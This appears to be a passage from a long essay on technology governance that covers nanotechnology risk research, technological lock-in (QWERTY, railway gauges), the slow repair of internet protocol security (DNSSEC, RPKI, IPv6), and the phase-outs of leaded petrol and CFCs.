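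| 2026 (White House request) | $1,449 million | $15.5 million | 1.1% |

The 2026 request makes a steep cut, a year after the National Nanotechnology Initiative's *NNI Supplement to the President's 2025 Budget* announced a record request of $2.2 billion for the field. It includes nothing for NIOSH's nanotechnology work, which received $10.5 million in 2024.

It's hard to say what share of research money should go to nanoparticle risks. Seaton was less keen than most of the working group to spend large sums on them, because Seaton ranked a theoretical risk well below pandemics, brain disease or ordinary air pollution. Seaton remarked that a panel studying one danger will always ask for more research on it without considering what else the money could do.

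### Studying social effects alongside the research

Nanotechnology also gave social scientists a chance to try a different kind of early work. In 2002 David Guston and Daniel Sarewitz proposed real-time technology assessment, in which researchers study a technology's likely social effects while scientists are still developing it. The researchers would look at how societies had handled similar technologies, map current research, track changes in public opinion, and share their findings with the scientists in time to affect their choices.

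The broader programme of anticipatory governance grew out of this. Its supporters try to imagine several plausible futures rather than predict one, bring members of the public into the discussion early, and put social scientists into laboratories. This is sensible when nobody knows what form a technology will take, since people who have thought about five possibilities should be less surprised by whichever one arrives. The American nanotechnology programme adopted much of the language of anticipatory governance, and the National Science Foundation paid for a network of centres to do the work.

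There is less evidence that public engagement changed the technology. The physicist Richard Jones, writing for the Responsible Nano Forum, thought a British public dialogue on nanotechnology in healthcare had begun to make a real difference to which science received funding. In Santillo's experience, many such discussions began from the assumption that nanotechnology was good and that the public only had to be persuaded of this or get used to it. Genus and Stirling report a similar criticism from other researchers, that public engagement remained marginal because people made the important commitments elsewhere, often before the public was invited.

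Jones and Santillo were both involved in the events they judged, and neither could compare them with what would have happened without dialogue. Their accounts show at most that engagement sometimes influenced which projects received money. Neither gives an example of a dialogue that prevented harm.

### The five tests

The forecast of self-replicating machines has not come true, although Drexler's circle gave no firm date for it. The forecast about particles was partly right. Some nanotubes behave like asbestos in rodents, but nobody has shown that they have caused cancer in a person. Seaton and Maynard both noted in 2009 that nobody appeared to have been harmed, but this was weak evidence of safety because mesothelioma usually appears decades after exposure.

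It was reasonable, given the evidence at the time, to think replicators were possible, since living things replicate and expert chemists could not settle the matter by argument. It was less reasonable to specify encryption and audit trails for a machine that nobody could describe. The worry about nanotubes was much less speculative, because researchers could see under an electron microscope that the tubes looked like asbestos fibres.

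It is hard to judge whether the guidelines were good in expectation. If they cost $1 million and the harm would have been $10 trillion, they were worth writing as long as *f* × *p* × *r* was more than one in ten million. Almost any plan meets that threshold when the harm is so large, so the calculation gives little help in choosing between plans. It also leaves out the damage to public debate that Drexler complained about, although Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, in which a swarm of tiny machines escapes, probably did more of that damage than a set of guidelines could. The particle research cost more, but people could estimate the size of the danger it addressed from the history of asbestos. The research was easily worth the money for nanotubes, and less clearly so for the many other particles.

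The guidelines achieved little because there was no industry to adopt them. Jacobstein, their main editor, believed that they had at least helped to educate researchers and policymakers, which may be true but is not a neutral judgment. The working group on particles had a more practical effect. According to Seaton, the mere mention of asbestos alerted people who made and used nanotubes, and regulators were able to issue advice on handling them. Seaton also thought that the report had prevented a dispute like the one over genetically modified crops. Seaton was not neutral either, but the advice to workers is a concrete result.

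If replicators had been real, the guidelines might have prevented accidents among careful developers, because a machine that needs an artificial vitamin could not keep copying itself in the wild. They would have done little to stop anyone who wanted to cause harm, and Jacobstein conceded that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get round most such controls. That is a serious gap, because a single failure could be disastrous. By contrast, the precautions against nanotubes did not have to be perfect, because each worker who avoids breathing in fibres is safer regardless of what happens in other factories.

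### Did a known mechanism make the difference?

The particle work is one of many cases in which people handled a new technology fairly well because it threatened a familiar kind of harm. But the toxicologists also had the advantage that nanotubes already existed, so they could buy some and inject them into mice.

The planners at Monterey also understood their mechanism. Exponential growth is simple arithmetic, and biologists know a great deal about organisms that spread out of control. But this knowledge was of limited use to the planners because they did not know what form the technology would take. They had no machine to examine, so they could not find out whether it would need a special fuel or how often it would make copying errors.

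Comparing two kinds of particle suggests that knowledge of the mechanism mattered as well. Nanotubes and rounder nanoparticles both existed in 2004, and the working group compared the nanotubes to asbestos and the rounder particles to air pollution. Toxicologists knew from the asbestos theory that they should measure length, and they had a useful answer within four years. The air pollution analogy gave them no such simple property to measure, and Seaton admitted in 2009 that scientists still couldn't predict which nanoparticles posed a real risk. Toxicologists needed to understand the mechanism only well enough to know what to test, since Jaurand and colleagues note that researchers still did not fully understand how asbestos causes harm.

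Some critics think that much of the remaining work was wasted because "nano" describes a size, not a hazard. *Social Control of Technological Risks* lists nanotechnology among technologies whose names cover too many different activities. Jacobstein wrote that most of chemistry would qualify by size alone. *Carcinogenicity assessment* notes that some asbestos contains fibres no more than 100 nanometres thick, the usual limit for a nanomaterial, so it would qualify too. The Foresight Institute complained in *Foresight's Standards for Molecular Nanosystems* that the International Organization for Standardization had worked on a definition of "nanotechnology" for three years without ratifying one. An unnamed contributor from British industry listed eight reviews, strategies and consultations since 2004 and asked "what good has it done?"

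The criticism is fair of much of the general discussion, but much less so of the nanotube experiments, which would have been worth doing whether or not they were called nanotechnology. Several of the scientists involved already studied asbestos or air pollution, and they began by pooling their existing grants. Jones adds that because toxicity research started late, toxicity came to dominate the public debate and crowded out questions about what nanotechnology might do in the longer term.

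The broad category of nanomaterials may still have helped at the start. Qasim Chaudhry, a British government scientist, recalled that before 2004 people argued "again and again" that nanomaterials were no different from the same chemicals in bulk and so needed no new tests. The working group gave regulators a reason to reject that argument. Once the experiments showed that a nanotube's shape matters, a rule based on length and stiffness would have made more sense than one based on size. But the EU's recommended definition of a nanomaterial still depends mainly on whether at least half of the particles measure between 1 and 100 nanometres.

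## How technologies become hard to change: internet protocols

When toxicologists injected carbon nanotubes into mice, few products contained nanotubes, so regulators could act on the results without asking people to replace much equipment. Internet engineers, by contrast, have understood some of the internet's worst weaknesses since the 1990s and have published fixes for several of them, but by then the unfixed version was spreading around the world.

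### How a small lead becomes permanent

The economist W. Brian Arthur (1989) showed in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* how popularity alone can make a technology hard to displace. He modelled people choosing between two technologies, each of which improves as more people adopt it.

Suppose people arrive one at a time, in random order, and half of them prefer option A while half prefer option B. Each person values their favourite at 10 and the other option at 8, plus 1 for every earlier adopter of that option. If the first three people happen to prefer A, they all choose it. The fourth prefers B, but B is worth only 10, while A is worth 8 + 3 = 11. So the fourth person chooses A, and so does everyone afterwards.

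A person who prefers B switches to A when 8 + *a* is greater than 10 + *b*, where *a* and *b* are the numbers who have already chosen each option. This happens once A leads by more than 2. People who prefer A switch to B when B has the same lead. Until then everyone picks their favourite, and the lead moves up and down at random, as if decided by coin tosses. On average, one option gets three ahead after only nine adopters. Each option is equally likely to win, so nobody can predict which will.

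The control cost, Collingridge's term for the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision, then rises quickly. When A is three ahead, a subsidy of just over 1 would persuade the next person who prefers B to choose it. After twenty more people choose A, the subsidy would have to exceed 21. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an early version of the same work, Arthur (1983) warned that a small subsidy at this stage has no effect, while a large one may drive out the leader and lock in its rival.

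How long a technology stays easy to change depends on how much people gain from choosing what others choose. In one version of the model in Puffert's *Path Dependence*, an option's value rises by 1 for every ten earlier adopters. One option must then lead by more than 20 adopters before every new adopter picks it, which takes 441 adopters on average.

Arthur thought something like this had happened to the car. Petrol engines seem to have gained their decisive lead over steam in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than the steam cars then on sale. Manufacturers such as Ransom Olds switched to petrol, and steam never caught up. Arthur cited later engineering studies suggesting that steam might have been the better choice if people had developed it as thoroughly as petrol, but he advised caution about such claims.

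Arthur also described a case in which, unlike in the example with 10 and 8, one option is worse for everybody. Option A is worth 10 to the first adopter and gains 1 for every ten adoptions, while option B starts at 4 but gains 3 for every ten. If everybody chose B, it would overtake A after thirty adoptions. But each newcomer compares what the two are worth today, so everybody chooses A. After ninety adoptions, A is worth 19 to the next person, whereas B would have been worth 31.

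In this much simplified model, people cannot delay their choice, they do not guess what others will choose, and nobody owns either technology. Arthur also noted that two technologies can share a market if the gains from popularity eventually level off.

### The dispute over QWERTY

The most famous example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) describes how Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the keys of an early typewriter to stop its type bars from jamming. Remington took over the machine in 1873 and finished the layout. By 1880 there were only about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and rival designs with no type bars to jam were appearing. One rival keyboard's home row held the letters DHIATENSOR, which can spell over 70 per cent of English words.

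Then touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, adapted to Remington's QWERTY keyboard. Offices bought QWERTY machines because trained typists knew the layout, and new typists learned it because offices had the machines. Manufacturers could by then change a keyboard cheaply, but typists could not easily relearn one, so other manufacturers switched to QWERTY. David concluded that competition had pushed the industry into "standardization on the wrong system". The main evidence was the Dvorak keyboard, patented in 1932. In US Navy experiments in the 1940s, typists who switched to it gained enough speed to repay the cost of retraining within ten days.

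The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disagreed. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak. According to Puffert, they showed that the experiments David relied on were dubious, and cited ergonomic studies that gave Dvorak an advantage of 2 to 6 per cent at most. They later argued that people can usually avoid getting stuck with a worse technology if they can foresee the problem and coordinate. For example, the owner of the better technology could sell it below cost at first, then recover the loss by raising the price once it was popular.

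Liebowitz and Margolis have the better argument about the keyboard's quality, but Puffert points out that they never addressed David's explanation of how QWERTY won. They suggested that manufacturers could have offered lessons on rival keyboards, but did not show that any had. Galbraith and Kay (2025) argue in *Hidden in Plain Sight* that the layout came from deliberate design and a strategy for protecting intellectual property, which would mean that accident played a smaller part. QWERTY is therefore good evidence that an early choice can last, though it does little to show that the lasting choice is a bad one.

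Puffert's railway example is stronger. George Stephenson built the first modern railways with rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart because he had used that width on coal tramways near Newcastle. Engineers have mostly favoured wider track, yet more than half of the world's railways use Stephenson's width. The original track and wagons wore out long ago, but each replacement had to fit the equipment still in use.

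Nobody has settled how common such cases are, and David admitted that one story cannot show this. Liebowitz and Margolis said that nobody had demonstrated a single case in which people stayed with a worse option that they could profitably have replaced. They accept that people can end up with a worse option when nobody could foresee the problem, or when coordinating a change would cost more than it was worth, but they do not count these as market failures. Collingridge described the same two conditions, ignorance at the start and a high cost of change later, so someone can accept their economics and still think the dilemma is serious.

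Their remedy also works only if the technology has an owner who expects to profit. Nobody owns the internet's basic protocols, so nobody can sell a safer one at a loss and raise the price later.

### Collingridge's sources of entrenchment

Collingridge studied entrenchment before Arthur's model appeared, mostly in large engineering projects. His cases included nuclear power, the space shuttle, irrigation schemes and high-rise flats built from factory-made parts. Genus and Stirling describe several reasons why he thought such projects were hard to correct.

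One reason technologies become hard to change is that other systems come to depend on them, as suburbs did on the car. Long lead times also make change harder. If a power station takes ten years to build, planners may have ordered several more before they find out that the design was a mistake. Large units add to the difficulty, because a country can hardly close one of two huge power stations but can close one of two hundred small ones. The experts who know most about a technology often work for the organisations committed to it. Collingridge thought that this made them too optimistic and helped those organisations avoid criticism.

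He also described a "hedging circle", using electricity as his example:

1. Planners don't know how much electricity people will want. They fear blackouts more than waste, so they forecast generously.
2. They build enough power stations to meet the forecast, usually of the type they already have.
3. Electricity is now plentiful, so people buy more appliances and use more of it.
4. Demand rises to meet the forecast. The planners conclude that they were right and forecast generously again.

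At each step, building more of the same looks like the safe choice. Planners never find out whether insulation or smaller generators would have been enough, because they judge every alternative by the risk of running short.

The internet looks flexible by most of these standards, but its parts have to be compatible with each other. It consists of millions of small units, and Collingridge recommended such systems because they keep more options open. Engineers can write new software in months, and one company can replace a router without asking anybody. The company can choose any manufacturer, but the new router still has to use the same protocols as the devices it connects to. In this respect the internet is much more like Arthur's model or Stephenson's railways than like a power station.

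### Protocols that trusted their users

A protocol specifies what a message looks like, what each part means and how the recipient should respond. Loading a web page involves several:

- The Domain Name System (DNS) turns a name such as example.com into a numerical address.
- The Internet Protocol (IP) labels each small packet of data with the addresses of the sender and the recipient.
- The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) puts the packets in order and asks for any missing ones again.
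- The Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) lets networks tell each other which addresses they can reach, so that packets take a route that leads to the right place.

Early versions of the internet protocols could detect damaged messages but could rarely detect deliberately false ones. A computer looking up an address accepted the first reply that appeared to match its request. When a neighbouring network announced that certain addresses were reachable through it, the receiving network accepted the claim without checking it.

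The internet's early designers were less careless about security than it now seems. Vermeer (2024) traces the internet's main ideas to researchers in the 1960s who wanted very different networks to be able to communicate (*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*). The US Defense Department paid for much of the early work, and Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn published the details of what became TCP/IP in 1974. At the start of 1983, the network connected only a few hundred computers, mostly at universities, military sites and research companies. Their operators often knew each other and worried more about equipment failures than fraud.

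### Could the designers have built security in?

The designers of the 1970s would have faced at least three obstacles. One was that computing was expensive. The first machines that passed messages around the ARPANET, the military-funded network that preceded the internet, had about 24 kilobytes of memory. Checking a digital signature on every routing message would have used capacity they needed to deliver messages.

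Cryptography was also largely secret. According to Vermeer, only governments made much use of it before the 1970s. Strangers now communicate securely using methods that depend on public-key cryptography, which academics published in 1976, two years after the TCP/IP design. With older methods, each pair of computers needs its own secret key, so a hundred computers need 4,950 keys and a million need about 500 billion. A central office could have handed out keys on demand, but somebody would have had to run it and everybody would have had to trust it.

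The US government also tried to keep the new methods from spreading. The National Security Agency (NSA) asked the National Science Foundation to stop funding cryptography research, without success. The government then classified encryption products as munitions and restricted exports for about two decades. Cerf recalled working with the NSA in the mid-1970s on a secure version of the network, using classified technology that he could not share with his colleagues. So a secure internet was technically conceivable, but one that was also open and international was probably impossible.

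Finally, nobody knew what people would use the network for. Designers who expected researchers to share files had little reason to protect credit card numbers. They might also have protected against the wrong threat. Vermeer suggests that a different design for DNS might have made it harder for authoritarian governments to censor the internet, but the designers of a research network would have had no obvious reason to plan for that.

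Securing the internet early could also have locked in a bad standard. In 1977 the US government approved an encryption method called DES. Its keys were so short that in 1998 campaigners built a machine that found one in 56 hours. If every computer had needed DES to connect, engineers would have had to replace it everywhere at once or leave old machines vulnerable.

These excuses apply less well to the later protocols. Engineers introduced DNS in 1983 and BGP in 1989, when public-key cryptography was well known. BGP's designers also knew that not everyone on the network could be trusted, because in November 1988 a self-copying program called the Morris worm had disabled thousands of computers. Strong protection would still have been slow to run and awkward to export, but by then designers left it out more because of these difficulties and their other priorities than out of ignorance.

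### Would a safer protocol have lost?

Even if the designers had managed to build security in, people might have chosen something else. Suppose option A in Arthur's example includes security features that lower its value to each user by 3 because they slow machines and add work. People who used to prefer A now value it at 7 and B at 8, so everybody picks B from the first day and A's security features protect nobody.

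*What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (Thaler and Aboba, 2008) gives some evidence for this worry. The paper, written for the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that advises on the internet's technical design, compares eight cases of success and failure. The protocols that spread met a real need and benefited early adopters before everyone else joined. Security made little difference to a protocol's initial success, because attackers usually ignored a protocol until it had enough users to be worth attacking.

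The early web sent passwords without encryption and had no protection for credit card numbers, yet it spread quickly. RADIUS, which checks the passwords of people joining a network, beat the rival protocol TACACS+, which supported encryption and had a better technical design in most respects. RADIUS won because its specifications and code were open earlier. Thaler and Aboba add that many successful protocols would fail protocol engineers' own review process today.

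But one of their successes was a security product, SSH, which lets people log in to a distant computer over an encrypted connection. The first time they connect, they have to accept the other computer's key without proof that it is genuine. Experts criticised this "leap of faith" because an attacker might be intercepting that first connection. The stricter alternatives required organisations to set up key servers or certificates first, and far fewer people used them. SSH needed only the two computers involved, and it protected the people who installed it.

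Thaler and Aboba chose their cases to illustrate a point, and eight cases cannot show what would have happened to a more secure TCP/IP. The cases suggest that people avoid security when it is expensive and depends on others, but there is much less reason to think that people avoid security that helps them immediately.

### Three unfinished repairs

Engineers have been trying for decades to fix the internet's naming and routing systems and its shortage of addresses. The shortage is a useful comparison, even though it isn't a security flaw, because everybody agreed early on that it was a real problem.

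| Repair | Problem | First standard | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNSSEC | Forged answers to requests for an address | 1997 | In 2025 about a third of internet users relied on servers that check signatures, but owners had signed only a few per cent of .com names |
| RPKI origin validation | Networks that announce addresses belonging to others | 2012 | By May 2024 more than half of routes for the older type of address had a signed record |
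| IPv6 | Too few addresses | 1995 | In 2025 just under half of Google's users connected over IPv6 |

These figures measure different things, so they don't show which repair has gone furthest.

### DNSSEC: signatures for names

When somebody types a web address, their computer usually requests the site's numerical address from a server called a resolver, often run by their internet provider. The resolver gets the answer from other servers and stores it for a while. If an attacker's forged answer arrives before the real one, the resolver stores the forgery and sends all of its users who look up that site to the attacker's computer.

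The security researcher Steven Bellovin discovered serious weaknesses of this kind in 1990 and held back his paper on them until 1995. Engineers published the first version of DNSSEC in 1997. It proved hard to run on a large scale, and they published a redesigned version in 2005. Three years later, Dan Kaminsky found a much faster way to plant forged answers. Software companies responded with a fix that made each request harder to guess. The fix was quick to install, but it also made DNSSEC seem less urgent. Operators signed the root of the naming system in July 2010 and .com in March 2011.

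DNSSEC works through a chain of signatures. The owner of example.com signs its address records. The operator of .com signs a fingerprint of the owner's key, and the operator of the root signs a fingerprint of .com's key. A resolver that already knows the root's key can follow the chain down and reject any answer with a bad signature.

DNSSEC protects a request only if the domain's owner has signed the name and the user's resolver checks the signature. Suppose a tenth of requests are for signed names and a third go through resolvers that check. If the two are unrelated, DNSSEC protects about 3 per cent of requests. Doubling the share of signed names would protect only another 3 per cent.

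The people who take on the work and risk of DNSSEC are also not usually the people who benefit. A site's owner has to manage keys, and a mistake can take the site offline for everyone whose resolver checks signatures. In September 2021 the messaging company Slack made a mistake while introducing DNSSEC, and some users lost access for about a day. Providers that check signatures may get the blame for other people's errors. In January 2012 NASA signed its site incorrectly, and some customers of Comcast, which had just finished turning on checks, accused the company of blocking NASA. People who are protected from a forged site never notice. Web encryption also catches many of the same attacks, so owners now have even less reason to adopt DNSSEC.

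### RPKI: permission to announce a route

In February 2008 Pakistan's government ordered providers to block YouTube. Pakistan Telecom did so by announcing that it was the destination for 256 of YouTube's addresses. The announcement was intended only for networks inside Pakistan, but a provider in Hong Kong passed it on. YouTube was announcing a block of 1,024 addresses that included those 256, and routers follow the more specific announcement. Much of the world's YouTube traffic therefore went to Pakistan, and the site was largely unreachable for about two hours.

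Engineers already knew that this could happen. In April 1997 a small American provider had accidentally announced routes to much of the internet. But the regional registries that allocate addresses began to issue certificates for them only in 2011, and the main standards for the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) followed in 2012. It has three steps:

1. The holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed record stating which network may announce them and how specific the announcement may be.
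2. Other networks download these records and compare them with the announcements they receive.
3. They discard announcements that contradict a record. If there is no record, they accept the announcement as before.

If YouTube had published a record and the provider in Hong Kong had checked it, Pakistan's announcement would have spread no further. Publishing a record takes little work, but it protects the holder only if other networks check it. Checking takes more work, and a network that discards a route because of someone else's error may cut off its own customers. Nor does checking fully protect those customers, since a network further along the route may have accepted the false announcement.

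Partial adoption still helps more here than with DNSSEC, because a few very large networks carry much of the world's traffic, and false announcements spread less easily if those networks reject them. In 2019 AT&T began to discard invalid routes from the networks it exchanges traffic with, and other large carriers followed. But this filtering created a new weakness. In January 2024 an attacker got into the registry account of Orange's Spanish network and published false records for its addresses. Other networks then discarded Orange's genuine routes, and many of its customers lost their connections for several hours.

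RPKI origin validation also leaves a gap because it checks who owns the end of a route but not the path in between. An attacker can therefore claim to be one step away from the rightful owner. A 2017 standard called BGPsec would close the gap by having each network on the path sign the announcement. If one network doesn't take part, the chain breaks, so early adopters gain almost no benefit, and hardly anybody uses it. Origin validation offers weaker protection, but it has spread because it still accepts routes that have no records.

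### IPv6: more addresses

IPv4, the older version of the Internet Protocol, allows about 4.3 billion addresses. Engineers saw a shortage coming in the early 1990s and published IPv6 in 1995, with enough addresses for any foreseeable use. But a computer that has only IPv4 cannot communicate directly with one that has only IPv6.

The engineers had managed a similar switch before. On 1 January 1983, the ARPANET dropped its old protocol and everybody had to use TCP/IP. Switching everyone on a single day, known as a "flag day", was possible with a few hundred computers. By 1995 there were millions, so the engineers planned for people to run IPv4 and IPv6 side by side until they could retire IPv4.

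*Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions* (Thaler, 2017), also written for the Internet Architecture Board, explains why adopting IPv6 took so long. Websites and internet providers would have had to pay for equipment and training, but everybody they wanted to reach already had IPv4. They also found cheaper ways to cope, such as network address translation, which lets a household share one address. Anyone can install it without waiting for others, so each network solved its own address shortage and had less reason to adopt IPv6.

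Some supporters exaggerated how secure IPv6 was or how soon IPv4 addresses would run out, which made some engineers sceptical of the whole project. Japan and South Korea offered tax incentives, and Belgium and Singapore required some companies to support IPv6, but Thaler thinks few of these measures did much.

The central stock of unused IPv4 addresses ran out in February 2011. In June that year large websites turned on IPv6 together for one day, because a site that did so alone risked losing visitors with faulty equipment to its competitors. They had agreed to switch back at the end of the day, but some found no problems and left it on. A permanent launch followed in June 2012, with large providers aiming to connect at least 1 per cent of their users over IPv6. Growth since then has come mostly from organisations that need a lot of new addresses, such as expanding providers and cloud companies.

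Even now, a website that dropped IPv4 would lose a large share of its visitors. Websites therefore keep it, so the remaining IPv4 users have no need to switch to IPv6. This is close to Collingridge's hedging circle. New companies pay much of the cost of keeping IPv4, since they have to buy or rent old addresses from others. Running two protocols also gives attackers more to attack, as Thaler points out, and they can choose the weaker one.

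### Early choices that make later change cheaper

The internet's designers could not have known in 1974 which protections people would need. They could have made protections easier to add later, though doing so is harder than it sounds.

Designers can leave spare fields in each message for future use, but Thaler found that this often fails. The designers of SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment, included a "security" field before they knew how people would use it, and the field later caused trouble. Even well-designed fields can stop working if nobody uses them, because programmers who have only seen one value may write software that breaks when another appears. Engineers call this "rusting", and some now send harmless unfamiliar values on purpose to make sure other people's software can handle them.

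Explicit Congestion Notification shows how hard it can be to change a widely used protocol. The feature lets routers warn computers about congestion before data is lost. Engineers standardised it in 2001 using spare bits in existing messages, but some home routers crashed when they received messages that used those bits. Firewalls began to strip out the new signals, and adoption stalled. In the late 2000s the makers of Linux and Windows servers took a safer approach, in which their servers would use the feature if another computer requested it but never request it themselves. The share of popular websites that supported it rose from almost none in 2008 to 65 per cent in late 2014. By then it was much less risky for other computers to start requesting it.

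Planning to replace a whole protocol can work better than including spare fields for later changes. When engineers designed HTTP/2, a newer version of the web's main protocol, they built a way for two computers to agree on which version to use and tested it by deploying several draft versions during development. Because it worked, they left out most of the spare fields, reasoning that introducing a new version would be easier than relying on a field that might have stopped working through disuse.

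Wi-Fi benefited from similar flexibility. Its first security system, WEP, had serious flaws and could not be extended, but the wider Wi-Fi standard was extensible, so engineers could develop replacements without starting again. Thaler and Aboba contrast this with some early online games, which were popular at first but failed because they had too little protection against cheating. They conclude that a protocol can survive security flaws if its designers can fix them later, but that flaws in a rigid design are often fatal.

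The ability to switch between versions creates a risk, because an attacker can pretend not to understand the stronger one. The US export rules led engineers to include deliberately weak encryption as an option in some standards, and many servers still accepted it in 2015, about fifteen years after the government had dropped most of the rules. Researchers showed that year that an attacker could trick a browser and a server into using the weak encryption even though both supported something better. The ability to switch will also help in the move to quantum-safe encryption, but only if operators turn off the old methods.

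## Late interventions that worked: leaded petrol, CFCs and web encryption

Secure routing is still unfinished after decades, but website owners encrypted most of the web's traffic within about five years. Governments everywhere have also removed lead from road fuel, and they have ended almost all use of CFCs in new refrigerators and spray cans. Leaded petrol, CFCs and the unencrypted web were all in use around the world when these efforts began, so Collingridge would have expected control to be expensive and slow. In each case control was slow to begin, but it was not especially expensive once it began.

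### Leaded petrol

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, a fault in which fuel burns too early. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. In October 1924 five men died of lead poisoning after making the additive at a refinery in New Jersey. The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted in a talk to engineers in April 1925 that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government noticed.

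Henderson was right. This was not ignorance in the strict sense, since doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, but they did not know whether the small amounts in exhaust would hurt anyone. The federal commission that cleared the fuel had examined only 252 men over a few months. It warned that wider use might change its conclusion and asked for more publicly funded research, but Congress never provided the money.

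For about forty years, the industry paid for much of the research on lead in the body. Much of that research came from Robert Kehoe, medical adviser to the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the lead additive. Kehoe argued that everyone's body contains lead, that people excrete about as much as they absorb, and that nobody falls ill with less than 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood. He had found lead even in Mexican villagers who lived far from traffic. Critics therefore had to find people whom exhaust had made ill, and few had the money to look.

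The most damaging challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had measured lead in meteorites to work out the age of the Earth. He had to build an exceptionally clean laboratory for that work because lead from outside kept contaminating his samples. In 1965 he estimated that Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead. Kehoe had mistaken a common level of lead for a natural one, and the Mexican villagers had been eating from lead-glazed pottery. An oil industry group stopped funding Patterson's work, and the National Research Council left him off its 1971 panel on lead in the air.

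Lead began to disappear from petrol mainly because of rules on other pollutants. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and unburned fuel in exhaust by 90 per cent. They chose the catalytic converter, which passes exhaust over platinum and palladium to turn these pollutants into carbon dioxide and water. Lead coats the metals and ruins the converter, so General Motors, which had helped to create the leaded petrol business, now needed unleaded petrol. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made larger filling stations stock it from 1974, and most new cars had converters from the 1975 model year. Drivers could keep their old cars, and sales of leaded petrol fell as they bought new ones.

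The agency also limited lead on health grounds, and won in court when Ethyl sued. In 1985 it ordered refiners to cut the lead in leaded petrol by about 90 per cent within a year. Refiners that could do this cheaply were allowed to sell allowances to those that could not. The agency estimated that the rule would add about $600 million to refining costs in 1986 and bring benefits worth several times that. A full ban on lead in road fuel followed in 1996.

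Americans' average blood lead fell from 14.6 to 9.2 micrograms per decilitre between 1976 and 1980, closely following the fall in leaded petrol. Among children aged one to five, the average fell from about 15 in the late 1970s to 3.6 around 1990, and is now below 1. Food companies had also stopped using lead solder in cans, so petrol does not account for the whole fall. A typical child's blood lead in the late 1970s was far below Kehoe's threshold, but about four times the level at which American health officials now recommend follow-up.

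McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated in 2022 that childhood lead exposure, mostly from petrol, had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or an average of 2.6 each. The total is rough because they had to reconstruct blood lead levels before 1976 from petrol sales. People born in the late 1960s lost an average of nearly 6 points. About 34 million children were born in the United States in the decade between Patterson's 1965 paper and the catalytic converter. If faster action had prevented the loss of even 3 points per child, the total loss would have been about 100 million points smaller.

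Other countries took longer. Petroleum Australia's *Official end to use of leaded petrol* (2021) says that almost all petrol in the world contained lead by the 1970s. The United States, China and India had given it up by 2002, when the UN Environment Programme began a campaign against it, according to *Leaded petrol runs out of gas, century after first warnings* (Kannampilly, 2021). But Smithsonian magazine's *Leaded Gasoline Use in Vehicles Has Now Officially Ended Worldwide* (2021) reports that 117 countries were still using it less than twenty years before its use in vehicles ended. Algeria sold the last of its stock in July 2021. The UN agency expects the change to prevent more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year.

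Much of this delay was avoidable even with 1920s technology. Midgley knew that ethanol also prevented knocking, but petrol needed far more ethanol than lead, and nobody could patent ethanol.

### CFCs

Midgley also led the team that developed CFCs as refrigerants in 1928. Unlike lead, they did harm through a mechanism that nobody knew about. Molina and Rowland described it in 1974:

1. CFCs are so stable that they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks off a chlorine atom.
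2. The chlorine takes an oxygen atom from a molecule of ozone, leaving ordinary oxygen.
3. A loose oxygen atom then pulls that oxygen away from the chlorine, which is free to attack another ozone molecule.

One chlorine atom can destroy as many as 100,000 ozone molecules this way. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light, so losing it means more skin cancer.

The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and a few other countries did the same. Manufacturers could easily switch to other propellants or a simple pump. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigeration, foam and electronics cleaning, and growth in these uses soon pushed world production back up.

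In May 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. Governments had signed the Vienna Convention, a general promise to cooperate, two months earlier, although AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) credits the discovery with both that convention and the Montreal Protocol of 1987. The discovery probably did help to bring about the protocol, which required countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Delegates signed it two weeks before researchers announced the flight measurements that tied the ozone loss to chlorine, so although the protocol came late in the spread of CFCs, it was still partly a precaution.

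A few dozen companies made nearly all of the world's CFCs, and the American company Du Pont made about a quarter. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue. Du Pont had largely given up looking for substitutes around 1980 because they would cost more and nobody would buy them without regulation. In 1986 it came out in favour of an international limit on CFCs, which would create a market for substitutes. Historians disagree about how much the prospect of profit influenced its decision.

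The first version of the protocol was too weak, but it was designed to be easy to strengthen. Scientists review the evidence at least every four years, and the member countries can then tighten the limits on chemicals the protocol already covers by a two-thirds majority. National parliaments don't have to ratify these changes, and in practice the countries have agreed on them without voting. In 1990 they replaced the 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for rich countries to 1996. They also set up a fund to help poorer countries switch and restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

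Slaper and colleagues calculated in *Nature* in 1996 that skin cancer rates would have doubled by 2100 under the original protocol and quadrupled with no limits. Under the 1992 revisions, they expected the increase to peak at almost 10 per cent around 2060. That 10 per cent is a fair measure of the harm done by acting late, although it assumes that people don't change how much time they spend in the sun.

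Countries have now phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025) gives the 2022 scientific assessment's projection that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The full version of the next assessment, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due at the end of the year.

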